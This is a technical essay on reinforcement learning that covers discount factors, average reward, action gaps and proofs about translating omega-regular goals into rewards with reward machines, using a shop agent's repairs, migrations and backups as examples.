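There is one way of averaging discounted values over states that removes the effect of γ altogether. Let $d_\pi(s)$ be the fraction of time that policy π spends in state $s$ in the long run. If the agent's state follows this distribution now, it will follow it at the next step too, so $d_\pi P_\pi = d_\pi$, where $P_\pi$ holds the transition probabilities under π. The discounted values satisfy $v = r + \gamma P_\pi v$. Averaging both sides with the weights $d_\pi$ gives

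$$d_\pi v \;=\; d_\pi r + \gamma\, d_\pi P_\pi v \;=\; \bar r(\pi) + \gamma\, d_\pi v, \qquad\text{so}\qquad d_\pi v = \frac{\bar r(\pi)}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\bar r(\pi)$ is the average reward. In the table, the two values of always serving average 5.00, which is 0.5 divided by 0.1, and those of always maintaining average 5.25.

Ranking policies by this weighted average is therefore the same as ranking them by average reward, whatever the value of γ. But an algorithm that maximizes discounted value does not necessarily maximize average reward, as Naik and colleagues warn. The patch-or-repair example shows why. At γ = 0.95, an agent facing a fault chooses to patch, because patching forever is worth 20 from that state and a 20-step repair is worth 14.3. Under the weighted average, patching scores 20 and repairing scores 40, because the weights depend on the policy, and a policy that repairs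 is in the repaired shop in the long run, where the value is 2/0.05. Common algorithms such as Q-learning do not use these weights. They choose the action with the highest estimated value in the current state, so for them γ still changes which policy is best.

Raising γ brings the two rankings into agreement. In the example with busy and quiet minutes, always maintaining is better from both states once γ exceeds about 0.952. In general, as γ approaches 1, the discounted value from any starting state, multiplied by $1-\gamma$, approaches the average reward. Naik and colleagues object that the agent doesn't know the required γ in advance and that learning becomes less stable as γ gets closer to 1.

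### Why a high discount factor is hard to learn with

Most of these algorithms learn by bootstrapping. They move the estimated value of a state towards the reward just received plus γ times the estimated value of the next state, so errors in one estimate feed into others. Even with a perfect model and a table with an entry for every state, a sweep over all states is only guaranteed to reduce the largest error to γ times its previous size. Halving that error can take 7 sweeps at γ = 0.9, 69 at γ = 0.99 and 6,932 at γ = 0.9999.

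Values can also grow as $\gamma$ approaches 1, since rewards between 0 and $R_{\max}$ allow values from 0 to $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. *On Value Function Representation of Long Horizon Problems* (Lehnert, Laroche and van Seijen, 2018) measures how varied the possible optimal value functions are by their Rademacher complexity, which is how well they can match random noise. This complexity is exactly $R_{\max}/(2(1-\gamma))$, regardless of the number of states. Part of this is only scale, because halving all rewards halves the complexity. But rescaling doesn't remove the difficulty, since it also shrinks the differences between actions.

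Those differences are called action gaps. In patch or repair, suppose the agent already knows it should carry out the 20-step repair and only has to decide whether to start now or patch once more first.

| γ | Repair now | Patch once, then repair | Gap | Gap as share of value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 163.6 | 162.9 | 0.64 | 0.39% |
| 0.999 | 1,960.4 | 1,959.4 | 0.96 | 0.05% |
| 0.9999 | 19,960.0 | 19,959.0 | 1.00 | 0.005% |

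As γ approaches 1, the values grow without limit, but the gap between them approaches only 1, the reward lost by waiting one step. At γ = 0.9999, a network has to estimate values near 20,000 accurately enough to detect a difference of 1. If it ranks them incorrectly at every step, the agent patches forever and loses half its reward.

Lehnert and colleagues prove a general version for environments in which the agent can get from any state to any other. If this takes at most $D$ steps on average, the largest action gap is at most $(1-\gamma^{D+1})$ times the largest value, because a mistake sets the agent back by at most roughly the time it takes to return. With $D = 10$, the gap is at most 10.5% of the largest value at γ = 0.99 and 0.11% at γ = 0.9999. The absolute gap has to vanish as γ approaches 1 only if the values stay bounded. Otherwise, the bound only guarantees that the gap shrinks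 relative to the largest value, although the paper describes gaps as collapsing when the horizon is long. Mistakes that the agent can never undo may leave large gaps at any γ.

In a fruit-collection game, neural networks had more trouble predicting values over long horizons than over short ones, even when they were trained on the true values. The networks didn't have to discover those values from experience, so the difficulty lay at least partly in representing them.

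### When a shorter horizon gives a better policy

When data is limited, planning with a lower discount factor, γ, may be better even for someone who cares about the distant future. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) distinguish this planning discount factor from $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$, the one used to judge the resulting policy. Their agent estimates the transition probabilities from data and then computes the best policy for the estimated model.

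A higher γ makes this agent more prone to overfitting, that is, to fitting its policy to accidents of the data. To show why, Jiang and colleagues fix the rewards and count the policies that would be optimal under some set of transition probabilities. Barring ties, only one policy qualifies at γ = 0, and the set never shrinks as γ rises. With 10 states and 2 actions, it eventually contains at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies, as long as the agent can't earn the top reward in every state. With $n$ samples of each action in each state, they prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the loss from planning in this way is at most

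$$\frac{\gamma_{\text{eval}}-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_{\text{eval}})(1-\gamma)}R_{\max} \;+\; \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\log\frac{2|S||A||\Pi_\gamma|}{\delta}},$$

where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions and $|\Pi_\gamma|$ is the number of policies just described. The first term is the cost of ignoring the distant future, and it falls as γ rises. The second is the cost of errors in the model. It rises with γ and falls with more data, so the best compromise moves towards $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$ as data accumulate.

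They tested this on 1,000 random environments with 10 states and 2 actions, setting $\gamma_{\text{eval}} = 0.99$. For each environment they generated 1,000 datasets at each of four sizes (5, 10, 20 and 50 trajectories of ten steps). The best planning γ rose with the amount of data, but its average stayed at about 0.65 or below. No fixed γ was best at every sample size. Choosing γ by cross-validation, in which the agent tests each candidate policy on held-out data, did nearly as well as the best fixed γ at every sample size.

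This is strong evidence about overfitting, but short-sighted planning did little harm in these environments. Every state offered some reward, and each action led to one of five randomly chosen states, so the consequences of a choice faded quickly. The bound does not rule out large losses in other environments. With $\gamma_{\text{eval}} = 0.99$ and γ = 0.9, its first term alone is 90, while no policy can score more than 100, and the term grows without limit as $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$ approaches 1. In patch or repair, an agent that plans with γ = 0.9 rejects the 20-step repair however much data it has.

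Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, prove that lowering γ in a standard bootstrapping method is equivalent to adding a regularizer, a penalty that keeps a model from fitting noise. After a small adjustment to the rewards and the learning rate, the method with a reduced γ produces the same sequence of estimates as the method with the full $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$ and a penalty on the squared value estimates. The weight of the penalty is $(\gamma_{\text{eval}}-\gamma)/(2\gamma)$, which is 0.05 for a reduction from 0.99 to 0.9. The penalty applies to states in proportion to how often they occur in the data, so it does nothing for states the agent never visited.

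In random 16-state grids, a lower γ improved the value estimates when data were scarce. It helped more when the data covered the states evenly and when the starting state influenced later states for longer. An ordinary penalty on parameter size, with γ left at 0.99, worked about as well. Amit and colleagues then trained simulated robots for at most 200,000 steps and scored them on undiscounted total reward. Values of γ around 0.99 were best with 200,000 steps, and lower values generally did better with fewer. The gains from lowering γ and from penalizing parameter size varied between robots. A good result at a low γ is therefore weak evidence about how far ahead the task requires an agent to look, since part of the benefit comes from reducing the effect of noise on the estimates, which other methods can sometimes do without shortening the horizon.

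### Training with one discount factor and scoring with another

Researchers commonly train with one γ and score with another. For example, they might train at γ = 0.99 and report the undiscounted total score in a game. Romoff, Henderson and colleagues (2019) point out in *Separating value functions across time-scales* that this can bias training away from the undiscounted goal. In *Reward Tweaking*, Tessler and Mannor (2020) try to correct the bias by learning a substitute reward under which an agent with a short horizon behaves well on the original total over a finite episode. They prove that a suitable substitute exists, much as Pitis shows that for any chosen γ some reward function fits, but the agent has to learn it.

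Actor-critic algorithms contain a less visible mismatch. The actor is the policy, and the critic is a learned estimate of values used to determine which actions the actor should make more likely. If the objective is a discounted sum from the start of an episode, theory requires the discount factor both inside the critic and as a weight of $\gamma^t$ on the actor's update for step $t$. Zhang, Laroche and colleagues (2022), in *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms*, note that practitioners usually discount in the critic but omit the weight on the actor's update. They cite a proof by Nota and Thomas that the resulting updates do not follow the gradient of any fixed objective, and an example in which they lead to a policy that is poor by both the discounted and the undiscounted score.

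The incorrect version still often works better. Zhang and colleagues trained PPO, a widely used actor-critic algorithm, on six simulated robot tasks with a limit of 1,000 steps. They scored it without discounting, so the theoretically correct setting for the critic was γ = 1, but the best value was always below 1. A higher γ makes the training signal noisier, but this explains only part of the result. When they gave the critic extra samples at each state, which should reduce noise, performance dropped sharply in four of the six tasks at γ = 1, but not at γ = 0.99. They infer that a critic with a longer horizon generalizes less well to states outside its training data.

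Zhang and colleagues also compared the two versions using the discounted sum as the score. PPO without the $\gamma^t$ weights beat the theoretically correct version in 8 of 12 tasks. They then reversed the sign of the reward once $\gamma^t$ fell below 0.05 (after about 300 steps at γ = 0.99), and the theoretically correct version won by a large margin in 10 of 12 tasks. Dropping the weights helps when late experience resembles early experience, because the network learns useful features from all of it, but it does harm when the two conflict.

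Saying that an agent was "trained with γ = 0.99" therefore doesn't establish its training objective. Without the $\gamma^t$ weights, states count in proportion to how often the agent visits them, which brings training closer to the average-reward view. But at γ = 0.99 the critic still has an effective horizon of only about 100 steps. With γ = 0.95 in the critic, an actor that always patches still learns to reject the 20-step repair, because weighting early and late steps equally doesn't change the critic's comparison of patching and repair.

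### Recent attempts to learn at longer horizons

One remedy, from *Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024), is for the agent to keep a running estimate of its average reward and subtract it from each reward before learning. This removes from every value the average reward divided by $1-\gamma$, which grows without limit as γ approaches 1, and leaves roughly the bias. In a loop of three states where one transition earns 3 and the others earn nothing, the ordinary values at γ = 0.99 are 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99. After centering, they are 1.01, −1.01 and −0.01.

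The method leaves action gaps unchanged but makes them larger relative to the values. In patch or repair at γ = 0.9999, subtracting the repaired shop's income of 2 from every reward changes the two values from 19,960 and 19,959 to −40 and −41. But the agent has to know the right average reward to subtract. If its estimate is off by $k$, every value is off by $k/(1-\gamma)$, and an agent that has only ever patched will estimate 1 instead of 2. That error slows learning but doesn't change the ranking of actions. A simple running average also fails when the agent learns about one policy while following a very different one, so Naik and colleagues use a second method that updates the average from the errors in the value estimates.

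In experiments on a queueing problem, Q-learning with centering kept its performance as γ approached 1, while ordinary Q-learning got worse. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) tested centering with several deep learning algorithms and found that it improved or maintained the performance of each. On simulated robots, the average gains in reward per step ranged from about 9% to 158%. Centering reduced the harm from a large γ but did not eliminate it.

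*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2025) directly tests whether the effective horizon has to cover the episode. The agent adjusts the population size of a genetic algorithm as it solves OneMax, the problem of finding a hidden string of $n$ bits. A good policy known from theory takes about 67 steps for 50 bits and 150 for 100 bits, so the effective horizon at γ = 0.99 covers the first case but not the second. The paper compares PPO with DDQN, a form of Q-learning with neural networks. The table gives the expected running time per bit of the best policies found (lower is better).

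| Algorithm and reward | γ | 100 bits | 200 bits | 300 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDQN, original reward | 0.99 | 6.44 | 7.05 | 8.62 |
| DDQN, original reward | 1 | 5.50 | 5.86 | 6.03 |
| DDQN, shifted reward | 0.99 | 5.44 | 5.72 | 5.99 |
| DDQN, shifted reward | 1 | 5.63 | 5.90 | 6.28 |
| PPO, original reward | 0.99 | 6.67 | 7.81 | 8.53 |
| PPO, original reward | 1 | 6.64 | 7.65 | 8.49 |
| Best possible policy | – | 5.31 | 5.61 | 5.75 |

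Setting γ = 1 is an option here only because every run ends. With the original reward, removing the discount brought DDQN most of the way to the optimum, as the horizon explanation predicts, but barely improved PPO. Nguyen and colleagues attribute PPO's result to the variance of its undiscounted returns, which grew steeply with episode length. In the rows with a shifted reward, they subtracted a constant from the reward at every step to encourage exploration, and γ = 0.99 then worked better than γ = 1. So DDQN had been limited by poor exploration as well as by a horizon shorter than the episode, and fixing exploration made the longer horizon unnecessary. They suspect that the shift destabilizes learning at high γ. Another possible reason is that the subtraction changes the goal, since a constant penalty per step favours shorter episodes in a task that ends, and at γ = 1 that penalty counts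 in full.

In *Short-to-Long*, Che, Ivanovic and Pavone (2026) use short horizons to learn features and keep the long horizon for choosing actions. They train four networks together on the same experience, with effective horizons of 4, 12, 35 and 100 steps. Each network passes its internal activations to the next longer one, but the longer network's errors do not alter the shorter one. Only the last network, with γ = 0.99, chooses actions. They reason that short-horizon targets change less during training. If the value estimate for a state 32 steps ahead changes, the effect on the current target is 21 times smaller at γ = 0.9 than at γ = 0.99.

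Across 57 Atari games, this design beat a strong single-network agent on 40. The median gain was about 5% of the difference between random play and a human's score. Giving all four networks γ = 0.99 lowered the average score, and so did replacing them with one network of the same total size, which suggests that the mixture of horizons matters, not just the extra capacity. On four simulated-robot tasks, the design won 465 of 720 matched comparisons, although it was behind on average during the first half of training. These gains come from learning better at γ = 0.99. The design doesn't raise γ, so the network that acts still has an effective horizon of 100 steps, far too short for the 1,000-step repair.

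## Translating never-ending goals into rewards

A designer who has stated a goal, such as finishing a database migration or making backups forever, must still translate it into rewards. A translation that preserves optimality exists for some combinations of goal and reward type, but provably not for others.

### What a translation has to guarantee

Suppose the shop agent must move the customer records to a new database, with no deadline (F *goal*). A direct cutover succeeds at once with probability 0.9. Otherwise it destroys the only copy of the records, and the agent can never finish the move. A cautious attempt succeeds with probability 0.01 and otherwise changes nothing, so the agent can try again. The best policy for F *goal* is to repeat cautious attempts, because this is certain to succeed eventually, after 100 attempts on average.

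The obvious reward is 1 on arrival at the goal. If success on attempt $k$ has weight $\gamma^k$, the two policies are worth

$$V_{\text{direct}} = 0.9\,\gamma, \qquad V_{\text{cautious}} = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \gamma^k \cdot 0.01 \cdot 0.99^{\,k-1} = \frac{0.01\,\gamma}{1-0.99\,\gamma}.$$

At γ = 0.99 these values are about 0.89 and 0.50, so the agent gambles with the records. Caution has the higher value only when γ is above about 0.9989, an effective horizon of roughly 900 steps. If a cautious attempt succeeds only once in 10,000 tries, repeating it is still certain to work eventually, but the required horizon grows to about 90,000 steps. No discount factor below 1 is high enough for every possible success rate.

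A designer who knew the success rates could choose γ to suit them, but an optimality-preserving translation has to work for any success rates. Alur and colleagues define such a translation as a computable procedure that produces rewards from the states, actions, starting state, labels and goal, without using the transition probabilities. Every policy that is best for the rewards must also be best for the goal, but the rewards may favour some of the goal's best policies over others.

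At γ = 0.99, the designer might add a penalty of 9 for losing the records so that the agent prefers cautious attempts. The direct cutover is then worth 0.9 − 0.1 × 9 = 0, and cautious attempts are always worth more than 0. But the same penalty produces the wrong policy in a shop where a cutover works with probability 0.8 and there is no cautious route. The best policy for F *goal* there is to try the cutover, but trying is worth about −1 under these rewards, so the agent never tries.

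### Why no discounted reward works everywhere

A more flexible option is a reward machine, a reward function whose memory is a finite set of internal states. At each step, it reads the latest transition (the old state, the action and the new state), gives a reward that depends on the transition and its internal state, and then updates that internal state.

Alur and colleagues prove that even reward machines cannot provide an optimality-preserving translation of F *goal* into discounted rewards, whatever the discount factor γ. Their proof uses an environment where the agent first chooses whether to jump or wait. Jumping leads to the goal with probability $p$ and otherwise to a dead end. Waiting leads to a state from which the agent reaches the goal with probability $q$ at each step.

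1. Set $p = 1$ and $q = 0$. Jumping always reaches the goal and waiting never does, so jumping must earn strictly more, by some margin $\varepsilon$.
2. Because of discounting, there is a step $T$ after which all later rewards together are worth at most $\varepsilon/2$.
3. Raise $q$ to a tiny positive number. Waiting is now certain to reach the goal eventually. But the agent is almost certainly still waiting at step $T$, so the value of waiting rises by little more than $\varepsilon/2$ at most, and jumping still earns more.
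4. Lower $p$ slightly below 1. Jumping can now fail, so waiting is the better choice for the goal. The value of jumping drops only slightly, however, and it remains the better choice for the rewards.

The proof doesn't assume that the machine's memory is finite, so it also holds for rewards that depend on the entire history. A small change extends it to G *safe*.

This result is compatible with Blackwell's theorem, because the theorem allows the sufficient discount factor to depend on $p$ and $q$. But a designer who knows only that the probabilities are all multiples of one thousandth can get a sufficient discount factor in advance from the bound by Allamigeon and colleagues.

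### Average reward can measure success directly

Replacing the discounted sum with the average reward solves the problem for F *goal* and G *safe*. For F *goal*, Alur and colleagues give a machine with two internal states that outputs a reward of 0 at every step until the goal appears and 1 at every step from then on. A history's average reward is therefore exactly 1 if it reaches the goal and 0 otherwise, so a policy's expected average equals its probability of success. The direct cutover scores 0.9 and repeated cautious attempts score 1, however rarely an attempt succeeds.

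The machine for G *safe* gives 1 at every step until the first violation and 0 forever after. It needs memory because a shop that has lost customer data may seem to be running normally a day later. Both machines read only labels, such as "goal" or "safe", so the same small machine works in every environment. Neither average reward nor the truth of F *goal* depends on how long success takes.

### Why "infinitely often" is harder

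A natural reward for G F *backup* is 1 for each backup and 0 otherwise, but the goal does not depend on how frequent the backups are. Suppose the agent can install one of two backup systems. The fast one makes a backup at every step but has a 10% chance of never working. The slow one always works and makes one backup every 100 steps. The fast system has a higher expected average reward (0.9 versus 0.01) but a lower probability of satisfying the goal (0.9 versus 1).

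A larger memory does not help if the machine reads only labels and the designer has to fix the machine before seeing the environment. Alur and colleagues prove this by comparing average rewards. A finite machine that reads only backups eventually repeats a cycle of internal states, which has some average reward. The same happens if it reads no backups. Every cycle with only backups must have a higher average reward than every cycle with none, because an agent might have to choose between those two futures. There are finitely many cycles, so there is a smallest gap between the average rewards of the two kinds.

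An environment can send the machine round a cycle without backups $m$ times, then make one backup, and repeat this forever. This satisfies the goal, but for large $m$ its average reward is barely above that of never making a backup, and so clearly below that of constant backups. Suppose the agent must then choose between this slow but certain system and one that makes backups constantly but has a small risk of permanent failure. The constant system earns more reward, even though the slow one is more likely to satisfy the goal. The proof relies on choosing $m$ after the machine is fixed, so that backups are too rare for that particular machine.

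### Why rewards need memory

In *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024), Le, Wagner and their co-authors let the designer use the environment's states and actions as well as its labels. They first show that rewards without memory still fail. In their example, a car should visit a petrol station exactly once. In the shop, the corresponding goal is to send exactly one notice about a price change.

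Suppose the shop returns to its ordinary state after the agent sends the notice, and the agent then waits there forever. Its average reward is the reward for one step of waiting. An agent that never sends the notice also waits there forever, so it has the same average. If one policy is optimal for the rewards, so is the other, although only the one that sends the notice satisfies the goal. Knowing the transition probabilities does not help, because nothing in the example is random. A reward machine with three internal states (no notice, one notice, more than one) solves the problem by giving a reward of 1 only while exactly one notice has been sent.

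Some goals, such as G F *backup*, do not depend on any finite beginning of a run. Le and colleagues show that memoryless rewards fail for some of these goals too, even though they might seem to need no such counting. Their proof uses a variant of the choice between the fast and the slow backup system.

### A reward machine that works for every omega-regular goal

Their main result is that every omega-regular goal has an optimality-preserving translation into average reward, provided the reward machine can read states and actions. The machine rewards settling into a pattern of behaviour that satisfies the goal, so how often backups happen no longer matters.

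The construction is easiest to follow if the designer knows which transitions are possible, though not how probable they are.

1. **Run an automaton alongside the environment.** Le and colleagues use a deterministic Rabin automaton, which never has a choice of transition. It comes with a list of pairs of state sets. It accepts a sequence if, for at least one pair, it visits some state in one set infinitely often and the states in the other only finitely often. The shop's state and the automaton's state together form a combined state.
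2. **Find the places where a history can settle.** An end component is a set of combined states, with certain allowed actions, in which the agent can stay forever and get from any state to any other. Under any policy, the states and actions that recur forever make up an end component with probability 1. The component is accepting if visiting all its states infinitely often satisfies the automaton. A policy's chance of success is therefore its chance of settling in an accepting component.
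3. **Remove the freedom to idle.** Being inside an accepting component isn't enough. A component that allows both waiting and making backups is accepting, but an agent could wait in it forever. The designer therefore picks simple accepting components, which allow exactly one action in each state. Every accepting component contains a simple one, which the designer can find by striking out surplus actions while keeping a route to an accepting state. An agent that takes the remaining actions forever satisfies the goal with probability 1.
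4. **Reward commitment.** The machine gives 1 at each step in one of the chosen components. If the agent takes any action there other than the prescribed one, the machine gives 0 from then on. Where components overlap, the earliest on the designer's list determines the action.

Two inequalities show that this works. Every history has an average reward of either 0 or 1, and it can average 1 only by staying in a simple accepting component forever. A policy's average reward is therefore at most its probability of satisfying the goal. Conversely, any policy can be changed to take the prescribed actions forever once it reaches a chosen component. The new policy's average reward is at least the old one's probability of satisfying the goal. The highest average reward therefore equals the highest probability of satisfying the goal, and any policy that achieves that average also achieves that probability.

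In the backup example, the slow system now scores 1, because all 100 steps of its loop earn a reward, including the 99 without a backup. The fast system scores 0.9.

If the designer does not know which transitions are possible, the machine lists those that have occurred and works out the components from this list. Taking an unprescribed action in a component stops the rewards only until a new transition occurs, which may reveal a different component. The list can grow only finitely many times. If the agent repeats an action forever, all of its possible outcomes eventually occur with probability 1, so a component that looks accepting forever is a real accepting component.

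For example, suppose each backup has a one-in-a-million chance of ruining the disk and making further backups impossible. Until the disk fails, repeated backups look like a safe loop and earn 1 per step. After that, every step earns 0. The average reward is 0, which is correct because this policy is certain to break the goal eventually. Average reward ignores any finite beginning, so the million or so undeserved rewards don't affect it, and the machine can correct its mistakes.

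The machine can be very large. If the shop has three states and three actions and the automaton has two states, there are 54 conceivable transitions and up to $2^{54}$ possible lists, more than $10^{16}$. Storing one list takes only 54 bits, but a table-based learning algorithm needs separate entries for each list it encounters. If the possible transitions are known in advance, the machine is about as small as the automaton.

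### How the results fit together

| Rewards | What they may depend on | Goal | Is there a translation? | Proved by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted | The entire history | F *goal*, G *safe* | No | Alur and colleagues |
| Average | Labels, with finite memory | F *goal*, G *safe* | Yes | Alur and colleagues |
| Average | Labels, with one finite machine for all environments | G F *backup* | No | Alur and colleagues |
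| Average | The current transition, without memory | Exactly one visit | No | Le and colleagues |
| Average | States and actions, with finite memory | Every omega-regular goal | Yes | Le and colleagues |

The two results about finite machines for G F *backup* differ in what the designer knows when building the machine. The impossibility proof fixes the machine first, then gives the environment a loop in which backups are too rare for that machine. In the successful construction, the designer knows the states and actions but not the probabilities, and builds a larger machine for a larger environment. Alur and colleagues had explicitly left this case open.

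Discounting fails even with unlimited memory, because the first $T$ steps determine nearly all of a policy's value, and a policy that succeeds slowly may have made little progress by then.

### Why not reward the automaton's accepting marks?

Simpler schemes came earlier and remain common. Sadigh and colleagues proposed picking one pair from the Rabin automaton's list, rewarding visits to the set that should recur and penalizing visits to the other set. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) shows why this can fail.

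Suppose the shop must settle permanently in data centre A or data centre B and never crash. Its first move lands it in A or B with equal probability, and staying there is certain to satisfy the goal. But A and B belong to different pairs. If the designer rewards only the pair for A, an agent that lands in B will move again, with equal chances of crashing and returning to the start. In the corresponding grid example, such an agent succeeds with probability 2/3 instead of 1, whichever pair the designer rewards.

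*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) still describes the Rabin condition as difficult, if not impossible, to turn into a reward. Le and colleagues start from a Rabin automaton, but their machine rewards a whole component, so they don't have to choose one pair in advance. Most other schemes avoid this choice by using Büchi automata that are good for MDPs.

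### A small chance of stopping at each success

Hahn and colleagues change the environment as well as the rewards. At each accepting transition, such as a backup, the run moves with probability $1-\zeta$ to an added final state, where it earns 1 per step forever. Otherwise it continues as before. The average reward is then the probability of reaching the final state. The designer can simulate the extra random choice without knowing the environment's transition probabilities. Alur and colleagues call such a change a sampling-based reduction.

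A history with infinitely many backups reaches the final state with probability 1. A history with only $k$ backups should get no credit, but it reaches the final state with probability $1-\zeta^k$. The scheme therefore gives too much credit to policies that make many backups and then stop.

Consider a new backup system that works forever with probability 0.9 and otherwise never works. The old system always works at first, but after each backup it breaks down for good with probability $q$. Its chance of making backups forever is 0, but its value under the scheme is

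$$\frac{1-\zeta}{1-\zeta+\zeta q}.$$

With $\zeta = 0.99$ and $q$ = 0.0001, this comes to about 0.99, so the agent keeps the old system. It makes the right choice only if $\zeta$ exceeds $1/(1+9q)$, or about 0.9991. A more reliable old system would raise the threshold.

Hahn and colleagues prove that a sufficient threshold always exists. The undeserved credit is at most $1-\zeta$ times the expected number of accepting transitions before the history settles. The scheme is correct if, for every policy, this bound is smaller than the gap between the best probability of success and the next best. The expected number of transitions and the gap both depend on the unknown transition probabilities.

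If some policy satisfies the goal with probability 1, every $\zeta$ between 0 and 1 works in theory, because that policy has a value of exactly 1 and any policy that can fail has a lower value. In practice the difference may be too small to detect. In one test, an agent chose between two chains of states. One had many accepting transitions but ended in failure, and the other had none but ended in lasting success. If the failing chain had 20 accepting transitions and $\zeta$ were 0.5, for example, choosing it would be worth 0.999999. At low values of $\zeta$, Q-learning's value estimates for the two choices were equal after 20,000 episodes, and mixing the choices gave a success probability of 0.5. That probability jumped to 1 once $\zeta$ was high enough.

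### Two discount factors

*Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, 2019) replaces the coin flip with discounting. The agent earns $1-\gamma_B$ in accepting states, where the discount factor is $\gamma_B$, and nothing in other states, where the discount factor is a higher number, $\gamma$. If $\gamma$ were 1, a history with $k$ visits to accepting states would be worth $1-\gamma_B^k$, as in the scheme by Hahn and colleagues with $\zeta = \gamma_B$.

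Setting γ to 1 causes a different problem. In a loop without accepting states, the equation for the value would reduce to the value equaling itself, which is true of any number. Q-learning that starts with all values at 1 would never lower them. Keeping γ below 1 removes the ambiguity. Because many later papers use this reward, *On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives* (2024) studies when the equation has a unique solution.

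If $\gamma_B$ is too low, a finite number of successes earns nearly full credit, while if $\gamma$ is too low, a policy whose successes are far apart earns too little. Bozkurt and colleagues therefore let both approach 1, with $\gamma$ approaching faster, so that $(1-\gamma)/(1-\gamma_B)$ tends to 0. They prove that the value of every policy then tends to the probability that the policy satisfies the goal. Since only finitely many memoryless policies matter, there is a threshold for $\gamma$ above which every policy that maximizes the discounted reward is also optimal for the goal. As before, this threshold depends on the unknown probabilities.

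The experiments used $\gamma_B = 0.99$ and $\gamma = 0.99999$, which worked for robots in small grids. In one task, the shortest route to safety carried a 20% risk of entering a forbidden cell, and the robot learned a longer route that avoided that cell with probability 1.

For the shop, the same settings can favor the wrong policy. If the agent acts once a minute, a policy that is certain to make one backup a day forever has a value of about 0.41, even counted from the moment of a backup. A policy with a 0.5 probability of making a backup every minute forever and a 0.5 probability of never making one has a value of about 0.5, so the agent would choose it. With $\gamma_B$ unchanged, γ would have to exceed about 0.999993 to reverse that choice, and weekly backups would require a γ even closer to 1.

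Alur and colleagues show that a designer doesn't need two discount factors. The designer can use the higher one everywhere and add a chance of ending the run in states that should have the lower one. With these settings, the run would have about a 1% chance of ending at each accepting state, and the rewards there would need a small increase to compensate.

### A penalty in place of a discount factor

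Kazemi and colleagues avoid discounting by restricting both the goals and the environments. Their goals are "absolute liveness" goals: if a history satisfies the goal, it still does after any finite stretch is added to its start. F *goal*, G F *visit* and F G *stable* qualify, but G *safe* does not, because adding a single unsafe step at the start violates it. They also require a communicating MDP, so the agent can never permanently ruin its chances. Under these conditions, the best probability of success is either 0 or 1. The agent therefore never has to choose between a slow, certain backup system and a fast, risky one, the choice that made simple rewards for backups fail.

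The agent earns 1 for each accepting transition of a Büchi automaton. But the automaton can get stuck even if the environment cannot. For example, if the goal is "settle for good in A or settle for good in B", the automaton may have reached a state where only settling in A earns reward, even though the agent is better off in B. The method therefore adds an action that resets the automaton but not the environment, and penalizes the agent for using it.

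The penalty has to be large enough that an agent gains nothing by resetting forever. Kazemi and colleagues prove that any penalty above $1/p_{\min}$ is sufficient, where $p_{\min}$ is a lower bound on how often resets occur under the policies that never stop resetting. If one such policy resets once every 1,000 steps, the penalty must exceed 1,000 for the proof to apply. The bound again depends on the environment's dynamics.

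Even with a sufficient penalty, the guarantee covers only policies that choose each action from the current combined state alone. For F G *stable*, an agent could stay stable for one step and reset, then two steps and reset, then three, and so on. Its resets become so rare that its average reward equals that of an agent that stays stable forever, but it never stops resetting. The machine by Le and colleagues excludes such policies because an agent that abandons a component loses all later reward unless a new transition appears, which can happen only finitely often.

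### Choosing a parameter in practice

Schemes with a parameter remain in use. *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) covers goals about continuous measurements, such as keeping a temperature within limits for a set time, and still gives a discounted reward for each visit to an accepting state. *Convergence Guarantee of Dynamic Programming for LTL Surrogate Reward* (2024) recommends setting both discount factors in the two-factor scheme as close to 1 as possible. Alur and colleagues observe that practitioners using Hahn's scheme simply choose a large default value for its parameter.

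Learning gets harder as $\zeta$ approaches 1, but there is no way to tell from training whether a lower value is still above the threshold. As with the Blackwell discount factor, raising $\zeta$ until the learned policy stops changing is not a safe test. In the backup example with $\zeta = 0.99$, the agent that keeps the old system has maximized its reward, and the mistake shows only when that system breaks down, after 10,000 backups on average.

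## Why finite experience cannot guarantee success

The reward machine of Le and colleagues translates every omega-regular goal into average reward without changing which policies are best. The agent still has to find one of those policies from the data it collects. For goals that never end, no algorithm can guarantee finding one within a number of steps fixed in advance.

### What a PAC guarantee promises

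A PAC guarantee involves two tolerances. A policy is ε-optimal if its value is within ε of the best possible value $V^*$, and δ is the acceptable chance that the algorithm returns something worse. An algorithm that takes $N$ samples and returns a policy $\hat\pi$ has to satisfy

$$\Pr\left[V^{\hat\pi} \ge V^{*} - \varepsilon\right] \ge 1-\delta.$$

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the learner must have at least a 95% chance, in every environment, of returning a policy whose probability of satisfying the goal is within 0.1 of the best possible. For a given goal, $N$ may depend on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the transition probabilities, which the learner does not know. Yang and colleagues also require $N$ to grow at most polynomially in the number of states, the number of actions, 1/ε and 1/δ.

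Such algorithms exist for rewards over a fixed horizon $H$. When an environment's $S$ states and $A$ actions are few enough to list in a table, the survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts the requirement at about $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$, ignoring logarithmic factors. Doubling the horizon makes the requirement eight times larger, but a designer can still calculate it before training starts.

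Yang and colleagues prove that an LTL goal has a PAC algorithm if and only if it is finitary, meaning that some fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether the goal is met. F *goal*, G *safe*, G F *visit* and F G *stable* are not finitary, so they have no PAC algorithm.

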